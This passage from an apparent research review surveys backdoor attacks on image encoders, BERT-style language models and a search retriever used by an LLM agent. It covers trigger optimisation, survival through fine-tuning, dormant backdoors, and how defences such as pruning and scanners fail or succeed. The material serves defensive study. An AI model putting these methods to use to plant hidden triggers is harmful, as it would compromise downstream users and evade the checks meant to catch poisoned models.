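| Wave pattern | 1.43% | 90.61% | 74.69% |
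| Random noise | 1.54% | 19.64% | 0.84% |
| Optimised | 100% | 98.68% | 98.79% |

Only the optimised trigger worked on all three tasks, and its success rate on Caltech 256 was 98.79%, compared with 6.29% for the patch. This supports the idea that an early resemblance helps. Wang and colleagues also conclude that the other triggers fail because they don't make pictures resemble the target class, but that can't be the whole explanation. The wave pattern, which nobody had optimised to look like a sunflower, reached 90.61% on Caltech 101 but failed almost completely on CIFAR-100, while the patch did well on CIFAR-100 and poorly on Caltech 101. A backdoor can sometimes survive full fine-tuning without the first stage, but an attacker could hardly predict when.

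The success rate also fell sharply when Wang and colleagues tightened the limit on how far each pixel could change. They attribute this to the trigger being too faint to make pictures resemble the target class in the clean encoder. Because the trigger must cover the whole picture, an attacker can use it by sending the system a digital file, but not by putting a sticker on a road sign.

### How much does the trigger achieve on its own?

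A backdoor's effect is harder to measure when the trigger is optimised than when it is a white square. TransTroj first searches for a pattern that makes the clean encoder confuse other pictures with the target class, so the trigger is already an adversarial perturbation and might fool some classifiers built on the clean encoder, without any backdoor. Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happens, so we can't tell from their results how much of a 99% success rate comes from the altered weights. Jia and colleagues measured this baseline for BadEncoder.

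The BadVision experiments suggest how much of the resemblance likely comes from the pattern added to a picture and how much from altering the encoder. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* compared ordinary pictures, pictures with a universal adversarial pattern fed to an unaltered encoder, and pictures with BadVision's trigger fed to an altered encoder. On a CLIP encoder, the average similarity to the target image was 0.29 for ordinary pictures, 0.56 with the pattern alone and 0.85 with the full attack. A vision-language model using the encoder described the target's main subject in about 25% of cases with the pattern alone and in 100% with the full attack.

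On another encoder, EVA, the pattern alone raised the similarity only from 0.50 to 0.54 and succeeded about 2% of the time, against 99% for the full attack. In both cases, most of the effect came from the altered weights. But those systems generated captions from a frozen encoder, so the weights' share of the effect could be different for a fine-tuned classifier.

### Choosing reference images

The attack can fail when it relies on a single reference image. When Wang and colleagues used a particular photograph of a dog as the only reference for CIFAR-10, the success rate was 6.43%, because the downstream classifier didn't recognise the photograph as a dog. Jia and colleagues had the same problem with two of their truck images.

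Averaging ten reference images reduces this risk, and for a linear classifier on a frozen encoder the reason is simple. Such a classifier's score for an average of embeddings equals the average of its scores for the separate embeddings. The same holds for margins:

margin of c = average of the ten images' margins

If nine reference images each have a margin of 1 and the tenth, which the classifier gets wrong, has a margin of −2, the average margin is (9 − 2) / 10 = 0.7, so the classifier still assigns c to the target class. An attacker who can't test the user's classifier therefore doesn't need to know which image it misclassifies, as long as it classifies most of them correctly.

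### How fair is the comparison with earlier attacks?

Clean accuracy in these experiments means the accuracy of a classifier built on the clean model, so for a given model and task it shouldn't depend on the attack. The figures are identical for BadEncoder and TransTroj, but many are much lower for NeuBA. On pets, for example, the clean ResNet-18 scored 60.43% in the NeuBA experiments and 88.09% in the others, and the clean ViT-B/16 scored 73.48% in the NeuBA experiments and 92.75% in the others. The NeuBA experiments must have used different starting weights or a different training procedure, so part of the gap between NeuBA and TransTroj may not be due to the attacks.

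BadEncoder's low success rates may not all have the same cause. A tenth of CIFAR-10's test pictures belong to the target class, so a trigger with no effect would still score about 10%. The rates of 9.81% for ResNet-18 and 9.64% for VGG-11 are therefore consistent with fine-tuning having erased the backdoor. But the rate for ViT-B/16 was 0.09%. Unless Wang and colleagues left target-class pictures out of the count for this model only, its classifier must have mislabelled nearly all the target-class pictures that carried the trigger. Most likely, the trigger still had a strong effect but moved pictures to a different class. If so, the low rate is weak evidence that fine-tuning erased the backdoor.

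Jin and colleagues use a stricter measure, the flip rate, that avoids part of this ambiguity. It leaves out pictures that belong to the target class and counts a success only when the trigger changes the prediction from another class to the target:

flip rate = (non-target pictures that the trigger switches to the target class) / (all non-target pictures)

The ordinary success rate and the flip rate can differ greatly. On a task with two classes, tumour and no tumour, the attack that Yao and colleagues published in 2019 had an ordinary success rate of 57.02% and a flip rate of 1.89%. Using the flip rate would hardly change TransTroj's results, which are close to 100%, but it could reduce BadEncoder's 9.81% on CIFAR-10 to almost nothing. The flip rate would not separate the effect of TransTroj's trigger from that of its altered weights, which still requires a test on the clean model.

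BadEncoder's results also vary widely between studies. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025), which proposes a defence, reports that without the defence BadEncoder succeeded roughly 85% to 98% of the time on several combinations of encoder and task. The classifiers for house numbers in that study had a clean accuracy of only about 68%, which suggests that the encoder stayed frozen. In the BadVision experiments, where the encoder was certainly frozen, BadEncoder succeeded about 2% of the time on CLIP and 99% on EVA. Wang and colleagues' table is good evidence that BadEncoder is unreliable under full fine-tuning, but not that it is weak in general.

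### Results on CLIP

CLIP allows a comparison of all three ways to use an encoder. For the frozen encoder, Wang and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on the embeddings, although they call this linear probing.

| Use of CLIP | Downstream task | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | CIFAR-100 | 61.87% | 59.96% | 100% |
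| Zero-shot | Caltech 101 | 84.04% | 83.99% | 100% |
| Zero-shot | Caltech 256 | 85.32% | 83.52% | 100% |
| Frozen encoder, trained classifier | CIFAR-100 | 78.48% | 78.30% | 100% |
| Frozen encoder, trained classifier | Caltech 101 | 94.76% | 95.12% | 100% |
| Frozen encoder, trained classifier | Caltech 256 | 90.19% | 89.74% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | CIFAR-100 | 83.88% | 82.52% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | Caltech 101 | 95.97% | 95.45% | 98.85% |
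| Full fine-tuning | Caltech 256 | 88.54% | 86.84% | 99.11% |

The six results with a frozen encoder confirm that the attack works, but only the last three results, from full fine-tuning, test its durability. Full fine-tuning lowered the attack's success rate by at most 1.15 points. It also left a small loss of clean accuracy, 1.36 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.70 on Caltech 256, which was larger than the loss with a frozen encoder and a trained classifier.

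### What "task-agnostic" covers

Wang and colleagues call the attack task-agnostic, meaning that one backdoored encoder can affect many downstream tasks. To test this, they chose sunflower, leopard and kangaroo, three classes that appear in CIFAR-100, Caltech 101 and Caltech 256. For each class, the backdoor's success rate was between 97.24% and 100% on all three tasks. They also planted five backdoors in a single ResNet-18, each with its own trigger and target class, and fine-tuned the model separately for five tasks, where success rates ranged from 98.21% to 99.98%. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point on four of the tasks and rose slightly on the fifth, road signs.

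The downstream task included the target class in all these tests, as the paper's definition of "task-agnostic" requires. TransTroj, like BadEncoder, therefore works only if the attacker has guessed one of the user's classes.

An attack may fail even when the user's task includes the right class. Jin and colleagues tested their own attack, which stays dormant until fine-tuning, on two tasks with the same ten digits as classes. The flip rate was 45.22% after fine-tuning on photographed house numbers but only 0.04% after fine-tuning on handwritten digits, although the handwritten-digit classifier reached 99.39% accuracy. TransTroj worked despite at least one such mismatch between images, since reference photographs from the internet were effective for CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixel pictures. But Wang and colleagues didn't test it on anything as far from ordinary photographs as medical scans or satellite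 images.

TransTroj's six tasks are also all classification, so they don't show whether an object detector would inherit the backdoor. Liu and colleagues describe activating a backdoor across different kinds of task, such as detection and segmentation, as a separate challenge. TransTroj's trigger covers the whole image, so part of it would fall inside every region a detector examines, but its training objective concerns one embedding for the entire image.

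### Later tests of the durability argument

Wang and colleagues released their code, but nobody seems to have independently replicated TransTroj, and later studies often leave it out. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), which proposes a way to detect triggered inputs, used BadEncoder and three other kinds of encoder backdoor in its experiments, but not TransTroj. Jin and colleagues compared their attack with four earlier ones under full fine-tuning, but not with TransTroj.

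Their results are still relevant to TransTroj. They planted NeuBA in a ResNet-50 and fine-tuned the model to classify satellite pictures. NeuBA's success rate fell from 97.81% to 7.46%. They counted any wrong answer as a success, and a fine-tuned classifier of this kind gets about 7% of clean pictures wrong, so little or nothing of the backdoor remained. This agrees with the low success rates for NeuBA on ResNet-18 in Wang and colleagues' table, despite the doubts about that baseline.

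Another experiment by Jin and colleagues is less favourable to the durability argument. They ran their own attack with several triggers, including one from the 2019 attack by Yao and colleagues. That trigger is designed to bring triggered pictures close to the target class in the model's features, much as TransTroj's first stage does, but fine-tuning largely erased its effect. A trigger that Jin and colleagues had optimised against simulated fine-tuned models kept a high success rate. In that setting, resemblance to the target class before fine-tuning wasn't enough to make the backdoor last.

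This isn't a direct refutation, because Jin and colleagues' method, unlike TransTroj, also suppresses the backdoor before release, which may have weakened the trigger before the user's training began. Jin and colleagues found CLIP harder to attack than ResNet-50 and suggest that its embeddings move more during fine-tuning, whereas TransTroj's success rate on a fine-tuned CLIP never fell below 98.85%. The tasks also differed. Most of Wang and colleagues' tasks involve kinds of animals and objects that their models had already learned to recognise, so fine-tuning may have had less to change. Running TransTroj on satellite pictures, with the clean model as a baseline, would show whether its durability depends on that familiarity.

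## What fine-tuning, layer resets and pruning remove

Training a downloaded model on clean data sometimes removes a backdoor, but less reliably than users often assume. Latent Backdoor, a 2019 attack that several later papers use as a baseline, shows that the result depends heavily on which layers the user trains.

### A backdoor that relies on frozen layers

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, altered a "teacher" classifier so that pictures with the trigger produced nearly the same activations at one chosen internal layer as pictures of the target class. The released teacher did not include that class. For example, an attacker might plant a backdoor for a certain politician in a model that recognises film stars, then wait for someone to adapt it to recognise politicians. When the user adds the politician as a class and trains the last layers, the new classifier learns to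 link those activations with the politician's name, and the backdoor starts to work.

With 3 to 50 pictures of the target class, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time on handwritten digits and 100% on American road signs, faces and irises. On three of the tasks, accuracy on clean inputs was slightly higher than with a clean teacher. On faces it was 91.8%, compared with 97.4% with a clean teacher. A user could notice this loss only by building a second classifier on a clean teacher.

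The attack works however the user trains the later layers, as long as they freeze the chosen layer and everything before it, because the earlier argument about embeddings and margins then applies at that layer. The attacker can also influence which layers users freeze, because publishers commonly recommend which layers to freeze in a model's instructions. Yao and colleagues point to tutorials from Google and Facebook that suggested training only the last layer.

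To test what happens when a user ignores such advice, Yao and colleagues tied a trigger to the fourteenth layer of a 16-layer face model and varied the number of frozen layers. The attack's success rate was 100% with the first fourteen layers frozen and fell to 0% when training reached earlier layers. Jin and colleagues quote this result as a fall from 99% to 0%. *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the slides for Yao and colleagues' conference talk, puts the boundary at the fourteenth layer itself. The triggered test pictures showed only people outside the user's classes, so none could count as a success just by belonging to the target class.

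Training more layers also lowered clean accuracy, because the user had only about 6,000 pictures of 65 people and the model began to overfit. As a compromise, Yao and colleagues suggest that the user estimate the earliest layer an attacker could have used and train from that layer onwards. Their own attack worked poorly at earlier layers, but they expect that an attacker with more data and computing power could do better, so the estimate might be wrong.

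### Why clean data can erase a backdoor it never shows

Consider a single neuron in a backdoored encoder, with the output

max(0, s − 0.5)

where s is how strongly the earlier layers respond to a white square. On clean pictures s is 0, so the output is 0. On pictures with the trigger s is 1, the output is 0.5, and the later layers use it to move the embedding towards trucks.

Fine-tuning changes each weight according to its effect on the model's errors. On clean pictures, this neuron outputs 0 even after a small change to its own weights, so those weights don't affect the errors and get no updates from them. The weights that carry its output onwards get none either, because they multiply a zero. More clean pictures won't help if the neuron outputs 0 on all of them. Many training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which could weaken the connection over a long run.

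However, the neuron depends on earlier layers, which respond to edges and colours in every picture. Fine-tuning adjusts those layers for the user's task. If their response to the white square falls from 1 to 0.4, the neuron outputs max(0, −0.1) = 0, and the backdoor stops working. This is one way the catastrophic forgetting described earlier can happen.

Clean fine-tuning can therefore remove a backdoor by accident, when it changes weights that the backdoor shares with ordinary recognition. This is consistent with the findings that Latent Backdoor and BadEncoder fail under full fine-tuning and that TransTroj, whose trigger resembles the target class, survives.

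### Pruning the silent neurons

If fine-tuning can't change neurons that are inactive on clean data, a user could delete them instead. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested this on three backdoored classifiers. They ran clean inputs through each network, recorded the average output of every neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removed neurons starting with the least active. They stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. Pruning reduced the backdoor's success rate from 99% to 0% for a face recogniser whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses, from 77% to 13% for a spoken-digit recogniser, and from 98% to 35% for a road-sign classifier.

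Pruning the first neurons had no effect, because neither clean nor triggered inputs activated them. The backdoor failed only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. A user without the trigger can't tell when this happens, and so has to keep pruning until accuracy drops.

Liu and colleagues then built a stronger attack that made the network use the same neurons for clean and triggered inputs. Pruning alone no longer worked, because removing the backdoor would also remove neurons the classifier used for clean inputs. But fine-tuning can change those neurons, because they are active on clean pictures. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend pruning first and then fine-tuning, which they call fine-pruning. In some cases it reduced the attack's success rate to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4%.

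Later attacks have been harder to prune away. When Yao and colleagues applied fine-pruning to a face classifier infected with Latent Backdoor, the attack's success rate began to fall only after they had removed a quarter of the neurons, and clean accuracy eventually dropped below 11.5%. *Backdoor attacks against transfer learning with pre-trained deep learning models* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack designed to withstand pruning and retraining. They report that the attack improved success rates on images by 27.9% to 100% against those defences.

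### Resets and pruning against TransTroj

A layer reset is more drastic than fine-tuning. The user replaces a layer's weights with random ones and retrains the layer, which also discards weights that fine-tuning on clean data would have left unchanged. Wang and colleagues tested resets and pruning on a ResNet-18 with the TransTroj backdoor. The downstream task was classifying cat and dog breeds, and the target class was Samoyed.

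| Treatment | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.73% | 88.33% |
| Last four convolutional layers reset | 32.92% | 79.49% |
| Half of the channels pruned | 89.59% | 76.73% |

A channel is roughly the convolutional network's equivalent of a neuron. The reset worked better than pruning. It removed most of the attack's success and lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, while pruning removed about a tenth and lowered accuracy by 11.6 points. The success rate stayed high when fewer than four layers were reset. Even 32.92% is far above the roughly 3% expected from guessing among 37 breeds.

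The optimised trigger may explain why so much of the backdoor's effect survived. If the early layers represent the trigger as somewhat similar to a Samoyed, new later layers trained on real Samoyeds will learn to respond to it again. Without a clean-model baseline, we can't tell how much of the 32.92% comes from this similarity.

They conclude that resetting layers can't protect a model and keep it useful. That is reasonable for this task, which has only 3,680 training pictures, but a user with more data could retrain the reset layers better and might lose less accuracy. In their pruning test, they pruned after every block of the network, whereas the original method prunes only in the last convolutional layer. They also don't say whether they fine-tuned the model afterwards, which might have recovered some accuracy.

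### Backdoors that appear after fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues' Poison-then-Hide produces an encoder with what they call a dormant backdoor. The trigger has little visible effect at release, but once the user has fine-tuned the whole model on clean data, the model assigns inputs containing the trigger to the target class. Latent Backdoor is also dormant in the sense that the released model lacks the target class, but its effect depends on layers that the user leaves frozen.

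Jin and colleagues used three pairs of datasets in their main experiments. They adapted a model trained on everyday pictures (CIFAR-10) to house numbers (SVHN), with each of the ten digits in turn as the target class. They adapted models trained on ImageNet to 45 kinds of scene photographed from above (RESISC), with "parking lot" as the target, and to microscope images of tissue with and without tumours (Camelyon17), with "no tumor" as the target. The attacker and the user had different pictures from the same collection.

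On the RESISC scenes, Poison-then-Hide's success rate with a ResNet-50 rose from 0.01% before fine-tuning to 87.05% afterwards, and clean accuracy reached 92.87%. With CLIP, the success rate rose from 6.11% to 60.41%. None of the four earlier attacks in the comparison exceeded 23% on this task after fine-tuning. The advantage was much smaller elsewhere. On house numbers, Poison-then-Hide reached 54.10%, while two earlier attacks, Hibernated Backdoor and FAB, reached 53.81% and 52.33%.

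In a harder test, the attacker had pictures from RESISC, while the user fine-tuned on UC Merced, another set of aerial scenes that also includes parking lots. The stricter flip rate is the better measure for this test.

| Model | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder | Attack success rate | Flip rate | Best flip rate of an earlier targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.00% | 94.11% | 87.46% | 17.93% |
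| CLIP | 92.27% | 61.04% | 48.91% | 0.62% |
| DINOv2 | 91.34% | 55.78% | 39.74% | 5.29% |

The ResNet-50 result is strong evidence that a backdoor can still work after full fine-tuning on clean data. The CLIP result is less stable, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17 points either side of the average. On tissue images from a hospital absent from the fine-tuning data, the flip rate with a ResNet-50 was 71.81%, compared with 63.26% for Hibernated Backdoor, though the confidence intervals overlap.

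Jin and colleagues suggest that the backdoor survives because the encoder uses the same features for it and the user's task, so fine-tuning tends to keep both. They say their mathematical results don't explain why fine-tuning brings the backdoor back. The evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

### What the attacker has to know

All these results assume that the attacker has guessed the family of tasks and the target class, and has pictures similar to the user's. The UC Merced test relaxed the last assumption only slightly, since the attacker and the user both had aerial scenes with parking lots. The attack failed when the pictures differed more, for example when users fine-tuned on handwritten digits instead of house numbers. It also failed when only the test pictures changed. Models fine-tuned on house numbers had a flip rate of only 1.07% on handwritten digits, although they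 classified 89.18% of those digits correctly.

Within the right family of tasks, a large amount of clean data didn't remove the backdoor. In one experiment, the attacker had 3,000 pictures of house numbers and the user had about 200 times as many. The attack's success rate was 55.29%, no lower than when the attacker had 73,000 pictures.

Which pictures the user had mattered more. Jin and colleagues gave the user clean, correctly labelled copies of the 919 pictures to which the attacker had added the trigger. With all 919 in the user's training data, the flip rate fell from 99.64% to 0%. With a quarter of them, it averaged 45.77% but varied greatly between runs. Clean pictures can evidently undo a backdoor without showing the trigger if they contradict what the encoder learned from the same pictures. A user can't know which pictures those are, but an attacker who relies on a popular public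 dataset runs some risk that the user will train on the same ones.

### Seven defences

Jin and colleagues tried seven defences, mostly on the ResNet-50 adapted to RESISC scenes. Two of them, Neural Cleanse and DECREE, scan a model for a backdoor. Neural Cleanse uses trigger inversion, an optimisation search for a small pattern that would act as a trigger. It flagged none of five models before fine-tuning and one of five afterwards, but the true target class of that model wasn't among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious. DECREE, which scans encoders directly, flagged none. DeDe, which filters suspicious inputs, rejected 79% of clean inputs with ResNet-50 and 89% with CLIP. The attack still succeeded on 95.56% of the inputs that DeDe accepted with ResNet-50.

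Three other defences, fine-pruning, MIMIC and MARTINI, try to repair the model. MIMIC retrains an encoder to imitate a reference encoder, and MARTINI reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to resist it. Jin and colleagues measured the success rate after each repair and again after fine-tuning on clean data.

| Repair | Success rate after repair | Success rate after further fine-tuning |
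|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning, before the user's fine-tuning | 0.16% | 60.46% |
| Fine-pruning, after the user's fine-tuning | 20.13% | 47.63% |
| MIMIC with a clean reference, before | 0.33% | 19.93% |
| MIMIC with a clean reference, after | 0.33% | 6.70% |
| MIMIC with a pruned copy as reference, before | 3.80% | 47.49% |
| MIMIC with a pruned copy as reference, after | 2.89% | 25.06% |
| MARTINI | 99.85% | 81.50% |

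Fine-pruning a finished classifier lowered its accuracy from about 92% to 61.69%. Training it a little more, as most users would, restored both the accuracy and much of the backdoor. MIMIC did best with a clean reference encoder, which a user may not have. The MARTINI result is harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues say they applied MARTINI to a fine-tuned model, but their starting figures (92.21% accuracy and 99.51% attack success) are those of the encoder before concealment, so they may have tested a different version.

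The seventh defence, CLIP-Inspector, worked. It flagged all five backdoored CLIP models, and its repair cut the attack's success rate to 2.15%, about chance for 45 classes, while leaving clean accuracy at 95.07%. It applies only to CLIP, and Jin and colleagues don't report how often it flags clean models. Still, the result shows dormant backdoors can be detected in principle.

### Testing before and after adaptation

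A dormant backdoor limits what testing a released model can show. With Latent Backdoor, Neural Cleanse can't run on the teacher, because it searches for a trigger for each class in the model and the teacher lacks the target class. With Poison-then-Hide, even a tester who had the trigger would see almost no effect from applying it to the released ResNet-50.

The 0.01% success rate was measured before fine-tuning, when the model classified only 2.09% of clean RESISC scenes correctly, no better than guessing. It shows that the trigger didn't produce the answer "parking lot" in a model that couldn't yet do the task, but not that a linear probe trained on the released encoder would be free of the backdoor. Jin and colleagues tried one lighter form of adaptation, LoRA, in which the user trains a small number of added weights. With 2.54% of the weights trainable, the attack succeeded 54.98% of the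 time on house numbers, though they ran this test only once.

A clean scan by a model-sharing website is therefore weak evidence that classifiers built from the model will be free of backdoors. Users need to test the adapted model, and again after each further round of training. Repairs need the same repeated testing, since several in the table looked successful until the model was next fine-tuned.

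Testing after adaptation is more likely to find the backdoor, because it is now active, but the user still doesn't have the trigger. Neural Cleanse found little in the fine-tuned Poison-then-Hide models, and on a classifier with Latent Backdoor it recovered a pattern quite unlike the real trigger. A website could also fine-tune each uploaded model on several common tasks and scan the results. This would take much more computation than a single scan, and it could reveal a dormant backdoor only if one of those tasks were close enough to the attacker's intended task.

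## Backdoored representations in language models

Text models can carry the same kind of backdoor as image encoders. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, a fixed list of numbers, for each token in an input table. Later layers combine these vectors into an output representation for each token, which also reflects the surrounding words. An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing either the input table or these layers. Most of the early studies used BERT, a Google model that adds a special token to the start of every text. Classifiers usually take only that token's output representation as input, so it serves as the embedding of the whole text.

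### Changing the vector of a rare word

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used rare letter strings such as "cf" as triggers and gave them the vectors of words associated with the target class. If the target class was "positive review", they picked ten strongly positive words, took their vectors from a fine-tuned model and put the average in the trigger's row of the table:

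v(trigger) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀) / 10

They then trained the whole model on texts with the trigger, adding a penalty for changes that the user's fine-tuning would tend to undo.

A rare word is a good trigger because the model uses a word's embedding row only when that word occurs in the input. If the user's data never contain the trigger "cf", fine-tuning leaves its row largely unchanged, like the silent neuron in the earlier example. Fine-tuning can still change the layers that process the vector.

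In the main test, the user fine-tuned all of BERT's weights to classify sentences from film reviews. The trigger made the backdoored model classify 100% of negative sentences as positive, compared with 4.2% for a clean model. Without the trigger, the backdoored model's accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for the clean model. The attack was just as successful when the attacker had only reviews from IMDb, Yelp or Amazon. It also worked with the names of five technology companies as triggers, so a company could use the attack to get reviews that mention its name classified as positive.

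Spam was harder to disguise, perhaps because it contains so many other clues. Even an attacker with the user's own training data got only 57.8% of it past the filter. When the user trained with a higher learning rate (larger changes at each step) and smaller batches, the attack's success rate on film reviews fell to between 50.0% and 63.1%. With those settings, replacing the vectors without the further training had a success rate of 30.1% to 38.6%, so the new vectors explain only part of the effect.

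Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, found that an attacker could backdoor a model by changing only the trigger word's embedding vector, which in BERT is 768 numbers out of about 110 million. They used optimisation to find the best vector. On an already trained film-review classifier, the attack's success rate was 100%, and clean accuracy stayed at 92.55%.

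The two accuracies had to be the same because a text without the trigger word never uses the altered embedding row, so the model's output for it doesn't change. No test set, however large, can reveal this attack unless it contains the trigger word.

Yang and colleagues also ran the attack with sentences from Wikipedia instead of reviews, and reached success rates of 98.61% to 100% on three collections of reviews. They call this attack "data-free", but it still requires a classifier with known labels, because the attacker's search requires a target label. In separate tests, the attacker had either the user's reviews or a similar collection, and the attack's success rate was at least 98.33% after the user fine-tuned the altered model.

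Both groups propose much the same check. The user inserts each word of the vocabulary into a few clean texts and looks for words that push almost all of them into one class. Kurita and colleagues' triggers stood out clearly in the review and toxicity classifiers, but less so in the spam filter, where the attack was weaker. The check needs a finished classifier and can miss a trigger made of several words.

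Later work applies the idea to models that write text. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes EmbedX, which finds a vector that causes the unwanted behaviour and then adjusts the vectors of real tokens to match it. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) uses an optimised vector to keep a model from finishing its reasoning. In both attacks, the vector causes the effect regardless of what the trigger words mean.

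### Sending triggered text to a chosen output

The word-vector attacks above aim at a label that the attacker knows. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, instead trained BERT to give every triggered text the same output representation V, which they had chosen in advance. V might be a list of 768 ones. With f for the clean model and f′ for the altered copy, the two main parts of the objective are, up to a constant factor,

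L_trigger = ‖f′(x with trigger) − V‖²

L_clean = ‖f′(x) − f(x)‖²

These serve the same purposes as L₀ and L₂ in BadEncoder, with V in place of the reference image's embedding. NeuBA, the attack in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), also maps each trigger to a fixed vector, but it preserves ordinary performance by continuing the model's original pre-training at the same time.

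The attacker can't know which label V will receive, because the user's classifier doesn't exist yet and its training data contain nothing near V. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, and the second is 0 for every clean text. The user's linear classifier starts with small random weights. Training changes the weights on the first number but not those on the second, which always multiply zero. If V is (0, 1), a triggered text's scores are the initial random weights on the second number. If those are 0.02 for "spam" and −0.01 for "not spam", the classifier labels the text spam. Another training run might start with the two weights swapped and give the opposite label.

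Real embeddings are less regular, and full fine-tuning also changes the encoder, but Zhang and colleagues did find that the label a trigger produced changed with the random seed of the user's training. A NeuBA attacker therefore doesn't have to guess a class in the user's task, as a BadEncoder attacker must, but can't choose which label the trigger will produce. The NeuBA attacker can learn the label later by sending texts containing the trigger to the finished system.

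An attacker can improve the odds of getting a desired label by planting several triggers with different vectors. Suppose one trigger produces the vector V and another produces −V. Given V, a linear classifier with two classes chooses the first class when d · V + c is positive, where d is the difference between the class weights and c is the difference between the constants. Given −V, the value is −d · V + c. When |d · V| > |c|, the two triggers get different labels, so one of them produces the label the attacker wants.

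For tasks with more classes, Shen and colleagues spread eight vectors evenly, like the corners of a cube. On average, the triggers reached 95% and 90% of the labels in two four-class tasks. In a nine-class task, they reached 67.8%, where eight triggers could reach at most eight of the nine labels (89%). With sixteen triggers, coverage in the nine-class task rose to 82%.

### How well these backdoors survive fine-tuning

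Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with the NeuBA backdoor for sentiment, toxicity and spam. Using the best of six triggers for each label, success rates ranged from 91.9% to 100%. Performance on clean text was within half a point of a clean model's. When Shen and colleagues tested all six triggers in the NeuBA model that Zhang and colleagues had released, the best succeeded 98.7% of the time, but the average was 31.0%. Their own method averaged 78.3% with the same symbols as triggers. Shen and colleagues were testing a competing method, but the gap between the best trigger and the average is real and matters to an attacker who can't tell in advance which trigger will still work after fine-tuning.

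Success also depends on how often the trigger appears in a text. Shen and colleagues counted how many copies they had to insert before the label changed. They used film reviews to plant both their own backdoor and Kurita and colleagues', then compared the two. On Amazon reviews, their attack needed 1.30 copies on average, against 2.35 for the earlier one. On abusive tweets, a different task, it needed 1.14 against 6.27. A backdoor tied to an output vector thus carried over to a new task much better than one tied to a label. Both did poorly on long emails, needing at least five copies on average.

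Training on more data weakened the backdoor, but more passes through the same data had little effect. Most triggers kept working until the user had about 128,000 reviews, and at 512,000 the backdoor no longer worked. Over 25 passes through a smaller set, the number of copies of the trigger needed rose at first and then levelled off. Shen and colleagues note that most public classification datasets have fewer than 100,000 examples, so many users wouldn't have enough data to remove the backdoor this way.

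The two groups disagree about common words. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, triggers that occurred in the user's data did much worse than rare ones, and their average success on spam was below 20%. Shen and colleagues found that "the" still worked with only 1.72 copies, although it occurred 40,124 times in the fine-tuning data. Words that mattered to the task did badly. In a sentiment classifier, "great" needed 8.40 copies and "bad" needed 14.8. They think fine-tuning changes how the model treats words that help with the task and has little effect on the others. This is plausible and would mean that a word's relevance to the task matters more than its frequency, but neither study tested the two separately.

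Shen and colleagues also swapped parts between a clean and a backdoored BERT, and found that the backdoor was in the layers rather than the input table. With the clean input table and the backdoored layers, triggered texts had the same output representation as in the full backdoored model (a cosine similarity of 1.00). With the backdoored table and clean layers, the similarity was −0.02. Inspecting the input table would therefore find Yang and colleagues' attack but miss this one. In an example sentence, attention from the special token that classifiers use to part of the trigger was unusually high in the later layers, which scanners can look for.

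Pruning worked better against NeuBA in BERT than against the image backdoors in the previous section. After fine-pruning, attack success rates were between 2.0% and 12.5% for five of the six labels, and clean performance fell by at most 1.2 points. The exception was the "not toxic" label, at 44.6%, though ordinary classification errors account for part of that. Resetting BERT's final layer was less reliable and left rates as high as 75.9%.

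NeuBA also works on images, but Zhang and colleagues found that its triggers tended to lead to the same class in networks such as ResNets that use batch normalisation, which rescales values between layers. This weakness may help explain NeuBA's low success rates on ResNet-18 in the TransTroj comparison.

### Search models, where the embedding decides the result

Many search systems use a retriever, a model that gives queries and documents embeddings and ranks the documents by similarity:

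score(x, d) = similarity(f(x), g(d))

Here x is the query, d is a document, and f and g are the two encoders. The user doesn't train a classifier on top, so an attacker who controls both encoders can choose a particular document as the target and check before release that triggered queries retrieve it. The document's embedding has the same role as a sentence embedding in zero-shot classification with CLIP.

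Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, tested this in a system where a language model searches repeatedly before answering. The user downloads the backdoored retriever and runs it on their own, unaltered documents. The attacker cannot control the model's later queries, but each search also includes the original question, so a trigger in the question is present in every search. Xu and colleagues chose an article on Pavia Cathedral as the target and the word "author" as the trigger. They used two retrievers, E5 and Contriever, and 1,000 questions from each of two collections. F1 measures the overlap between the system's answer and the correct one.

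| Questions and retriever | F1, clean retriever | F1, backdoored retriever, no trigger | F1, backdoored retriever, trigger | Triggered questions with the target found in every search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 59.41% | 57.04% | 28.07% | 100% |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 56.87% | 56.59% | 26.49% | 99.8% |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 72.42% | 71.15% | 48.67% | 100% |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 71.99% | 71.47% | 46.30% | 99.9% |

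The backdoored retriever's answers to ordinary questions were at most 2.4 points worse than the clean one's, so a test of answer quality would be unlikely to expose it. Counting how often each document is retrieved might work better, since the backdoored retriever returned the cathedral article for 1.8% to 2.7% of the questions without the trigger and the clean retriever returned it for none. But few users would keep such a count, and an attacker could choose a less conspicuous document.

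In other experiments, the trigger made the retriever return irrelevant documents or prolonged the search. The strongest attack that prolonged the search increased the average number of searches by 78% to 88% and lowered F1 by 24 to 29 points, so a backdoored retriever can cost its user money as well as reduce accuracy.

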